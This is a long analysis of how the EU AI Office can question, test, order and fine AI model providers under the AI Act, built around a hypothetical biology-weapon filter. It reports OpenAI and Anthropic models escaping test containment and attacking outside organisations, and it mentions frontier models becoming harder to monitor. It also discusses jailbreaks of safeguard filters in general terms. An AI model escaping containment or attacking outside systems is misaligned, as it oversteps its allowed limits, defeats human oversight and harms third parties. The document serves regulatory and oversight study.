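A few days before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to begin with priority issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. The first requests broadly fit that description. Virkkunen confirmed them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, and dated them to that week, which agrees with Mätzler's date of 24 August.

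News reports differ on how many companies received a request. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the first weeks of enforcement, puts the total at more than 30 providers. Euractiv uses the same figure only for companies that had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also described two separate strands, one on safety and security and the other more on copyright and transparency. The figure therefore most likely refers to the copyright strand, and the Commission does not appear to have published a number for safety and security.

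Virkkunen described three subjects in the safety strand:

- Security: how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- Outside evaluation: how much access external evaluators get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outside.
- Monitoring: how the company watches the use of a model after releasing it to the public.

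All three are relevant to the biology filter. An answer about outside evaluation could show whether testers had access to the model without the filter, and an answer about monitoring could show what happens to a user who keeps trying to get past it. But none of the public accounts mentions a question about why a company considers a safeguard state of the art.

Mätzler's account suggests that the AI Office also checked more basic matters. It expected providers to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

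The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In competition cases, the Commission uses that term for a request that comes before a binding decision, and it may have intended the same sequence here. Euractiv describes a similar escalation, in which the Commission can issue a new request if a company doesn't answer, and a company that ignores the new request risks a fine. Under the Act, each letter had to set a deadline, but the Commission does not appear to have announced the deadlines or any outcome of the August requests.

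The AI Office did not write to every provider because, Virkkunen explained, it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. On copyright, it contacted companies that had not published their training data summary or had not answered informal questions. Both choices are consistent with its stated preference for dialogue. They also mean that a company could avoid a formal request in August by staying in close dialogue with the Office, even if its safeguards were no better than those of companies that received one.

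### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 soon led to formal requests to companies already talking to the AI Office. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

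In mid-September, according to Cornelißen, the Commission had said only that it was in close contact with both companies, not whether either had received a formal request. By 9 October it had demanded information from both, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). These requests therefore seem to have come after the August letters, although some news coverage treats them as one round.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews article summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has since confirmed the requests, but apparently not the reason for them. If this account is right, it is the clearest public example of the AI Office turning to a formal power because it was not satisfied with what a company gave it voluntarily.

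The safeguard at issue was containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. A company that says its test environment is secure is making a safeguard claim, and in these incidents the barriers failed. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the AI Office's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The AI Office asked its questions after the companies had disclosed the failures. Asking about a disclosed failure is much easier than finding a weakness that nobody has mentioned. If only two engineers knew about a weakness in the biology filter, an official would have no incident to start from and could find it only by running a test or happening to ask the right question.

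In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission wanted further details from both companies. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a new round of requests or a fuller description of the October one.

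The questions about changed practices are probably the most useful for judging a safeguard, because a company that explains what it fixed also reveals what was wrong. Officials can also compare the answer with what the company told them before the incident.

The Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. A company can replace a filter several times in that period, so for some safeguard claims the AI Office may end up judging a version that no longer exists.

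There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question because both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research activities. The exemption matters because the AI Office can only make requests that are necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. A company could cite the exemption to resist questions about unreleased models, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold test results for a biology filter on a model that customers already use.

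### Information from insiders and customers

People outside the AI Office may know about a weakness before it does. When enforcement began, the office opened several channels for them to send it information, which it promises to keep confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can use the Whistleblower Tool to report possible violations securely. Their reports may be the best evidence of a dishonest claim. An employee might know that colleagues had broken the biology filter a week before launch, or that the company wrote its state-of-the-art justification only after the AI Office asked for it. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report infringements of the Act, but many of the relevant employees work in the United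 States, where that protection may be hard to use.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints under Article 89 of the Act. A complaint must give reasons, describe the facts and identify the provisions that the company thinks the provider has infringed. For instance, a company might discover that its customers can reach the model by a route that bypasses the biology filter.

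Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not models as such. A researcher who breaks the biology filter in a chatbot could probably still use the tool if the same company makes the chatbot and the model, because the AI Office then supervises both.

A tip is useful mainly because it can help officials decide which document to request or which attack to try. It doesn't establish whether a filter is state of the art, and some tips will come from people with a grudge or a competing product.

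### When the AI Office can test a model

Documents and tips can leave officials uncertain whether the filter stops attackers. Uuk reports that The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

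Article 92 lets the AI Office do this by evaluating a model. It may assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

The AI Office would normally have to request information before testing the biology filter for compliance. Even a complete reply of a thousand pages may not be enough to decide whether the company complies, though the company might argue that it makes a test unnecessary. If all the evidence for the filter comes from the company's own testers, an official may reasonably want to see whether someone else gets the same result.

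The risk ground doesn't depend on an earlier request, so it is better suited to an emergency. If someone published a jailbreak that reliably got past the filter, the AI Office could consult the Board and go straight to a test. It would mainly be investigating whether people can now get help with a weapon, not whether the filter is "state of the art".

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must name a contact point for the provider and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to look into the matter after informing the Board, but it does not have to act.

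The panel can also seek unpublished information. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists requests for information among the panel's powers. In practice, the panel has to persuade the Commission to send the request by showing that it needs the information for its tasks and that the request is proportionate. A panel member who doubts the biology filter could get the company's test results this way and then decide whether an alert is justified.

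The Commission had hoped to rely on such alerts to monitor models in the year from August 2025, before its own powers took effect (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert during the first ten months of that year.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert so far.

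### How deep the access can go

The quality of an evaluation depends on the access evaluators have. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the European Commission must specify in its decision the technical means, components and conditions of access, and set a time limit. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It can include everything the provider's own employees can access, and is not limited to that.

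The regulation names several kinds of access without defining them. For the biology filter, they would probably be useful in the following ways.

| Kind of access | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), through which other software sends the model questions | How often attacks get past the whole product | Whether the filter or the model's own refusals stopped an attack |
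| Internal access | How often the same attacks work with the filter switched off | Whether customers get the version that officials tested |
| Source code | Which requests the filter checks and which customers are exempt | How it handles questions that nobody has tried |
| Model weights | How easily further training removes the model's refusals | How good the filter is, because it is a separate program |
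| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the filter is actually running for customers | Attacks that the testers don't know |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state as it answers | What happens inside the system during an attack | Whatever the testers can't interpret |

A provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and for the number of requests that the system must handle. These minimums can determine whether a test is feasible. The 300,000 attempts needed to show that a filter fails less than once in 100,000 would take three weeks at ten a minute, but only a little over eight hours at ten a second. The provider's abuse monitoring would normally suspend an account that made these attempts, so the testers would need an exemption for most of the work.

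The AI Office seems to have the better argument that its power covers the filter as well as the model, although no court has decided the point. A company might object that the filter is a separate program, and the regulation does refer throughout to access to a general-purpose AI model. But in an evaluation on the compliance ground, officials have to establish whether the provider meets its duty to mitigate risk, and they can't do that without examining the main safeguard. The list of possible access also extends beyond the model to the hosting infrastructure and the state of the system.

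### Switching off the company's logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This makes it harder for the provider to block the testers' particular attacks, as does the Code's restriction on storing outside evaluators' inputs.

Abuse monitoring depends on logs, so a test with logging disabled can measure the filter but may underestimate the company's safeguards as a whole. The AI Office could run one test with logging off to examine the filter, then a shorter one with logging on to see how quickly the company notices an attack. The condition that logging must stop only "to the extent necessary" allows this.

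The company would still know about the evaluation, since it has to provide the access, and a dishonest company could give the testers a stricter filter than its customers have. The AI Office could detect this through access to the hosting infrastructure, or by trying some of the same attacks from an ordinary paid account and comparing the results.

### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, it normally finds them through a public call with published selection criteria. It can keep a standing list of experts so that it doesn't need a new call each time. This would help most with an urgent problem, such as a new jailbreak, because a new call could take longer than the test. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's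 ordinary procurement rules.

When assessing an expert's independence under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider in question, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with competitors matter because a tester who works for a rival might want to find a flaw in the biology filter. Earlier appointments by the Commission also count, perhaps because an expert who depends on that work for income could become too eager to please the regulator.

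These are factors for the Commission to weigh, and a recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A stricter rule might have left very few candidates, since the people who know most about breaking such filters often learned how by testing them for AI companies. The AI Office also held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

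Appointed experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security. The declaration follows the rules for the scientific panel, and a recital to those rules, available on EUR-Lex, recommends making panel members' declarations public. If the Commission also publishes the appointed experts' declarations, outsiders could judge whether an expert is too close to a company.

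A provider can object to an expert in writing if it thinks the expert lacks the necessary competence or independence. An objection does not by itself stop the evaluation. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks either, if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. This high threshold makes it hard for a provider to delay a test by objecting to the expert.

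### What a test can settle about the state of the art

The AI Office could refute a claim fairly easily with a test. It would need only one model and some competent attackers, who might get past the biology filter with a method that other companies already block.

Confirming the claim is much harder, because the most direct method is to run rival filters on the same model. The AI Office would need several companies to hand over their filters, and would need a legal ground for an evaluation in each case. A company with no compliance problem could reasonably object to supplying its filter to test a competitor's claim.

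A more practical method would be to test each model with its filter off and on. Suppose the filter cuts the success rate of attacks from 40% to 2% on company A's model, and from 10% to 1% on company B's. Company B has the safer product, but company A's filter reduces successful attacks by a factor of 20, compared with 10 for company B's. This comparison is still imperfect, because company B's model already refuses the easy attacks and leaves its filter with the hard ones.

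The AI Office would also have to use up-to-date attacks. A published method that no company has adopted might be better than every filter in the comparison.

### Whether an evaluation has taken place

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. It said it had "only sent requests for information", which suggests that it had not used Article 92 against OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents. It could have begun an evaluation of another company and kept it confidential.

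The nearest public equivalent is testing by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Cornelißen, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. Agence Europe reported in June that Anthropic had itself offered the agency access to its Mythos model, and that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. These tests could give the AI Office useful information about cyber risks, but they probably reveal little about a biology filter. A company that grants access voluntarily can set conditions or stop cooperating, but it can't lawfully do either once the Commission demands access under Article 92.

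## When a weak safeguard claim breaks the law

Suppose a company claims that its biology filter is state of the art, but the AI Office's testers get past it in two hours using a method that rival companies already block. The claim now looks false, but a false claim is not automatically an infringement. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can fine the company only if it finds a breach of the AI Act itself.

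A company that exaggerates how well its filter works may still have met its duty to mitigate the risk if its model lacks the biology knowledge to help anyone cause harm. But a company might breach that duty by relying on a poor filter, even if it describes the filter honestly.

### The four grounds for a fine

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model on four grounds. The table shows how they apply to the biology filter, using the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

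| Ground | Example | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act | The filter leaves a serious risk that the company should have reduced | Nothing |
| Not complying with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The company reports that no attack succeeded, when 40 did | A request under Article 91, though perhaps not for misleading information |
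| Not carrying out a requested measure | The company keeps the old filter after the Commission has told it to install a better one | A request under Article 93 |
| Not giving access to the model | The company refuses to let officials test the model without the filter | A request under Article 92 |

The last two grounds depend little on whether the claim was true. The Commission could fine a company for refusing to let anyone test its filter, even if the filter is excellent.

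### Failure to mitigate the risk

The most direct case against the company would use Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission would have to establish each of the following points:

- The company provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk.
- The danger is a systemic risk. Under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, it must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
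- The danger may stem from the model's development, release or use.
- The company did not adequately assess or mitigate it.
- The company acted intentionally or negligently.

A signatory would find it hard to dispute that help with biological weapons is a systemic risk, because the Code lists it as one. The argument would be about whether the signatory had reduced the risk enough. The Act does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk, and a filter that blocks half of all dangerous questions does mitigate the risk in the ordinary sense. But mitigation in that sense can't be enough, because any token filter would then satisfy the law.

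The Commission can use a signatory's own documents against it. The company defined in its Framework how much risk it would accept, and it relied on the Code to show that it complied with the Act. If officials find that the filter leaves more risk than the company said it would accept, the company will struggle to argue that the law requires less. A company that hasn't signed may not have written down such a limit, so the Commission would have to derive one from the Act's general wording and perhaps from what other providers do.

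The false "state of the art" label helps the Commission only a little. It may show that better filters existed, which would make it harder for the company to argue it could not have done more. But the Commission still has to show that the filter was inadequate for this model.

The Commission may find it easier to show a breach of the duty in Article 55(1)(a) to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. If the company tested its filter only with last year's attacks, the Commission could show that better tests existed and that the company didn't use them. It might not have to estimate the remaining risk. The company might reply that this duty concerns evaluation of the model, and that the filter is a separate program. This argument has some force, since testing a model without its filter is legitimate and often stricter. It is less convincing if the company's whole case for releasing the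 model depends on the filter.

### Misleading answers to a formal request

If the AI Office has asked for every successful attack on the filter and the company leaves out 40, the Commission has to compare the answer with the test logs, but it does not have to prove that anyone was in danger. This may be the simplest infringement to prove, provided officials obtain the logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the company remains fully responsible for what its lawyers supply.

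A claim to be state of the art is harder to call misleading, because it is partly a matter of judgement. The claim would mislead if the company had compared its filter with three others and come last. If the company had never made a comparison, the Commission could argue that the claim implied one. But a company that disclosed an honest comparison with poorly chosen rivals has probably made a mistake rather than misled anyone, and the Commission's officials could see from its answer why the claim was wrong.

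### A misleading Model Report that nobody requested

Signatories send their Model Reports because the Code requires it, usually without a formal request. It is an open question whether the Commission can fine a company for misleading statements in such a report.

The wording of Article 101 favours the Commission, because it seems to allow fines for misleading information that the Commission did not request. A provider can be fined if it failed to comply with a request under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", and the words after "or" do not mention a request. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, expressly limits the equivalent fine to information supplied in response to a request, so lawmakers knew how to write that limit and left it out of Article 101.

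The purpose of the rules supports the same conclusion. The AI Office asks signatories fewer questions because it has their reports, so it would be strange if a company could mislead officials without penalty in the document they rely on most.

The company's best counterargument is based on Article 91, which requires a formal request to include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This suggests that the lawmakers had replies to requests in mind, since a company that sends a Model Report on its own initiative receives no such warning. "Incomplete" also makes more sense for a reply, because the request specifies what the company has to supply.

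The Act doesn't mention Model Reports. It does require technical documentation, which the European Commission says providers give the AI Office "upon request". On the broad reading, a signatory could be fined for volunteering a flawed report, while a company that refused to sign and sent nothing could not be fined on this ground. That would discourage companies from signing the Code. EU courts also tend to interpret penalties strictly, because companies must be able to know in advance what the Commission can punish.

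EU merger law has a clearer rule. It lets the Commission fine companies for giving misleading information in a merger notification and, separately, in a reply to a request. In 2017 the Commission used both grounds to fine Facebook €110 million over information it supplied about its takeover of WhatsApp. Unlike signing the Code, though, notifying a large merger is compulsory.

The wording probably gives the Commission the slightly better argument, but basing a fine on an unsolicited report alone would be a considerable risk. The AI Office can avoid most of this problem by using Article 91 to ask the company to confirm that its Model Report is correct and complete. A false confirmation would be a misleading reply on either reading. If the company corrects the report instead, officials have what they needed. The request wouldn't make the original misstatement punishable, but the Commission could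 still use that misstatement as evidence that the company knew its filter was weak.

### When the Commission can order a better filter

The Commission may care more about getting the filter replaced than about punishing the company. Article 93 lets it "request" measures, and because a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine, a request works much like an order. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure where they are necessary and appropriate:

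- Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU.
- Measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The first item doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission can't simply tell the company to meet its duty to mitigate. It must evaluate the model before it can require a new filter. An internal memo in which the company's engineers call the filter useless would not be enough by itself. A jailbreak found by the UK AI Security Institute would not be enough either, unless it led the AI Office to do its own evaluation.

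Once it has evaluated the model, however, the Commission can act on a serious and substantiated concern about the risk, without proving that the company did anything wrong. It could therefore require a stronger filter from a company that had followed every rule and been honest throughout.

The Act does not define "serious" or "substantiated". If testers found a method that got the model to answer most questions about dangerous biology, and biologists confirmed that the answers would help a novice, the concern would very likely qualify. A single answer that anyone could find in a library probably would not qualify.

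Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to remove the model from the market than to require a better filter, because only the filter requires an evaluation first. This looks like a drafting accident. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 164* mentions mitigation measures for "identified systemic risks" without requiring an evaluation, but a recital can't remove a condition from an article. In practice, the Commission would still need a strong justification for a withdrawal, because the company would argue that a new filter would have been enough and that the Commission should have done the evaluation needed to require one.

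The Commission could take the smaller step of telling the company to complete its account of how it tested the filter, and the Commission would not have to evaluate the model first. For models with systemic risk, the documentation that Article 53 requires includes the company's evaluation results and its adversarial testing.

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. The authority must give its exact reasons for any of these measures and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

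### How a company's promises become binding

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If, during that dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Under Article 93, commitments don't depend on an earlier evaluation. The Commission could use them to get a better filter within weeks, whereas an order would have to wait for an evaluation. The company benefits too, because it chooses the solution and avoids a finding that it broke the law.

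How useful a commitment is to the AI Office depends on its wording. A commitment to "maintain robust biology safeguards" would barely help. The company could instead commit to something officials can check, such as having an outside team attack the filter for 20 working days every quarter and suspending access to the model's biology abilities if the team finds a universal jailbreak.

It is doubtful whether the European Commission could fine a company directly for breaking a commitment, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to carry out a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a commitment is something the company offered. Under Article 6 of its implementing regulation, however, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company doesn't respect its binding commitments. It can also reopen them if measures prove ineffective, if its decision to close them rested on misleading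 information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. The company would then face the original case again.

### Emergency measures

An evaluation takes time, and a working jailbreak for biological weapons might not leave any. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs two things:

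- Urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- A *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first look.

A reliable jailbreak of the biology filter circulating online would probably show urgency. It would not by itself show an infringement, since attackers can break even a carefully built and tested filter. The Commission would need some sign that the company had fallen short, such as a test log showing that it knew about the weakness before launch.

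A company might also challenge the power to impose interim measures, which the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention. The implementing regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) as its legal basis, and these authorise detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine. The company could argue that such rules can't create a new power to block a product.

The Commission can make a reasonable case that it has the power to order interim measures. Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order mostly brings forward something it could do anyway. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to have any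 effect. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this to AI models, and a company ordered to withdraw its main product would have a strong reason to challenge the order in court.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its procedure begins when the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. Opening them is not a finding of guilt, and the Commission must close them by decision if it concludes there are no grounds for one.

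Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The written reply can't exceed 50 pages, although annexes of evidence don't count if they are proportionate.

Twenty-one calendar days contain about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the Code gives as an example of suitable time for testing a model. A company that disputes the Commission's test of its filter may therefore not have time to run a proper test of its own unless it started early or gets an extension.

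The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with other companies' confidential information removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the company that hired them.

This matters a great deal if the case depends on the state of the art. Suppose the Commission argues that two rival filters block the attack that broke the company's. The company's engineers know its filter best, but they are not allowed to see how the rival filters work. Its outside experts can see this, so its defence depends on finding experts who can judge the comparison. The experts can ask for a non-confidential version to show the company, but they must ask within a week, and the Commission grants such requests only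 in exceptional cases.

The company cannot access internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so it may never learn if panel members disagreed about whether the filter was at the forefront. The Commission can still disclose and use such information when necessary to prove an infringement.

The access rules could also make the earlier, informal stage less productive. Under Article 9, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees that the Commission may give others access to them under these rules. A rival that might have explained its filter to help officials understand the field will be more cautious about doing so.

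### How long the Commission has

The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the day the conduct ended. Any investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total normally can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in litigation before the Court of Justice.

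If the company sends a misleading reply about its filter on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until about 1 March 2032 to impose a fine. A new request for information on 1 March 2031 would extend this to 2036, and further steps could extend it to 2037 at the latest. By then the company's employees and the technology will have changed, so a case that relies on what counted as state of the art in 2027 needs dated evidence from that year. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also be interrupted.

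### Intent and negligence

The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company would have trouble denying at least negligence if it released the model a week after its own staff had repeatedly broken the filter. But it has a good defence if it tested the filter with the best attacks known at the time and hired competent outside testers, and a method invented three months later broke the filter.

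Most cases will probably fall between these. A company might say it didn't know about the weakness because its tests hadn't found it, but that helps only if the tests were good. Providers must carry out adversarial testing, so a company that avoided looking for failures can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

If information is misleading, the Commission would have to look at how the company prepared the answer. A copying error in one table is different from a decision to leave out all foreign-language tests, but even the copying error could be negligent if nobody checked the figures.

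### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
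| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For a company with €100 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 15% of that revenue, five times the share that the largest companies face. Elsewhere in the Act, the maximum for small companies is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of revenue, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate, so a small provider would be unlikely to pay the maximum for a careless answer.

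When the Commission sets the fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether these commitments lower the fine. A signatory that carried out the Code's measures in good faith and made a mistake with one filter would probably get a discount. A signatory that promised robust safeguards and knew it didn't have them deserves no discount, and the Commission might treat the broken promise as evidence that the infringement was serious.

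Article 101 also refers to the amount of a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows each day until a company complies, but it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. If the Commission cannot impose periodic penalties, a very rich company could decide that paying one fine is cheaper than replacing its filter. The Commission would then have to start again with a new request or restrict the model.

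### Who must prove what

In competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. EU courts base this rule on the presumption of innocence, so it very probably also applies to fines under Article 101 of the AI Act.

The Act requires companies outside the Code to show that they comply by other adequate means. If such a company offers no evidence about its filter, the Commission could argue that failing to provide it infringes the Act, without showing that any attack succeeds. Nobody has tested that argument in court, and a cautious Commission would request the evidence first.

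Uncertain test results can therefore leave both sides unable to prove their case. Suppose testers made 3,000 attempts against the filter and none succeeded. The true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. The company may not be able to show from this result that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission can't use it to show that the filter is inadequate. The Commission would have a stronger case if it argued that the company should have tested more, or more cleverly, before relying on the filter.

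The Commission needs less proof to order a mitigation measure than to impose a fine, because a substantiated concern is enough for an order. Uncertainty about whether a filter works might therefore rule out a fine but still justify an order to improve the filter. This lower threshold for orders is probably right for protecting the public.

### How the EU courts would review the decision

The company can challenge a decision before the EU courts. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them.

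Judges give the Commission more room on complex technical questions, but they still check its work. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that courts must examine whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the General Court took a similar approach to complex technical assessments and did not replace the Commission's technical judgement with its own.

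Judges would therefore examine the Commission's evidence rather than try to jailbreak the model themselves. They might ask whether the 3,000 attempts in that evidence were 30 ideas repeated a hundred times each, whether the grading software had missed successful attacks, and whether officials had tested the version that customers used. If the Commission had good answers to these questions, its decision would probably survive even if the company's experts disagreed with it. If the Commission had overlooked one of them, the company could win without showing that its filter works.

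A finding that the filter was not state of the art would be especially open to challenge, because experts disagree about how to measure safeguards and the AI Office has published no register of what counts as state of the art. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on a plain failure, such as a known attack that worked on most of the dangerous questions.

### No known proceedings or fines by December 2026

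As of 6 December 2026, no formal proceedings or fines against a provider under these rules were publicly known. The Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents. The open letter that Uuk described in November called on EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, going beyond information requests to include evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

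If proceedings open, the companies will probably first invoke the research exemption, which covers models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could cite Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks that may stem from a model's development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models were already on the market in some form.

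Timing could be another obstacle. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. The duty to mitigate risk already applied to new models, but a company could object that the Commission can't fine it for something that carried no fine when it happened. The objection would not cover poor containment that continued into August, or a misleading answer to requests the Commission sent afterwards.

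## Whether the AI Office has the expertise and access it needs

To test the biology filter, the AI Office needs people who know how to attack it and enough access to interpret the results. Even experts can't tell whether the filter or the model's own refusals stopped an attack if they have only an ordinary customer account. Officials who lack that expertise may try only the attacks that every company already blocks, even with complete access.

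### The people who evaluate models

Published figures for the size of the AI Office's safety unit, which oversees models with systemic risk, vary a little. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official gave a figure of 38 two days later, out of 145 people in the whole AI Office. Departures or different counting rules could easily explain the differences.

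Another 34 people work in the regulation and compliance unit. The other half of the AI Office mostly does different work, such as promoting robotics and AI innovation, judging by the European Commission's list of units.

If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the Code's drafters assumed, the safety unit has between two and eight people per provider. Each provider has to report on four specified risks and on security, often for several models, so one or two people may end up judging every company's biology filter. The unit's strength in cybersecurity should help it get past such a filter, but judging whether the model's answer would help someone make a pathogen requires a biologist.

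The AI Office may get more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares describes the same number as a proposal that still depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has also advertised about 40 contract posts in two of the office's units, which are probably largely the same posts. If all 38 people joined the safety unit, it would double in size, but some will presumably supervise products such as ChatGPT, which the Omnibus added to the office's work.

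Filling the posts will be difficult. In autumn 2025, the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, but technical employees at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring also takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The safety unit did attract researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK AI Security Institute, but at least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

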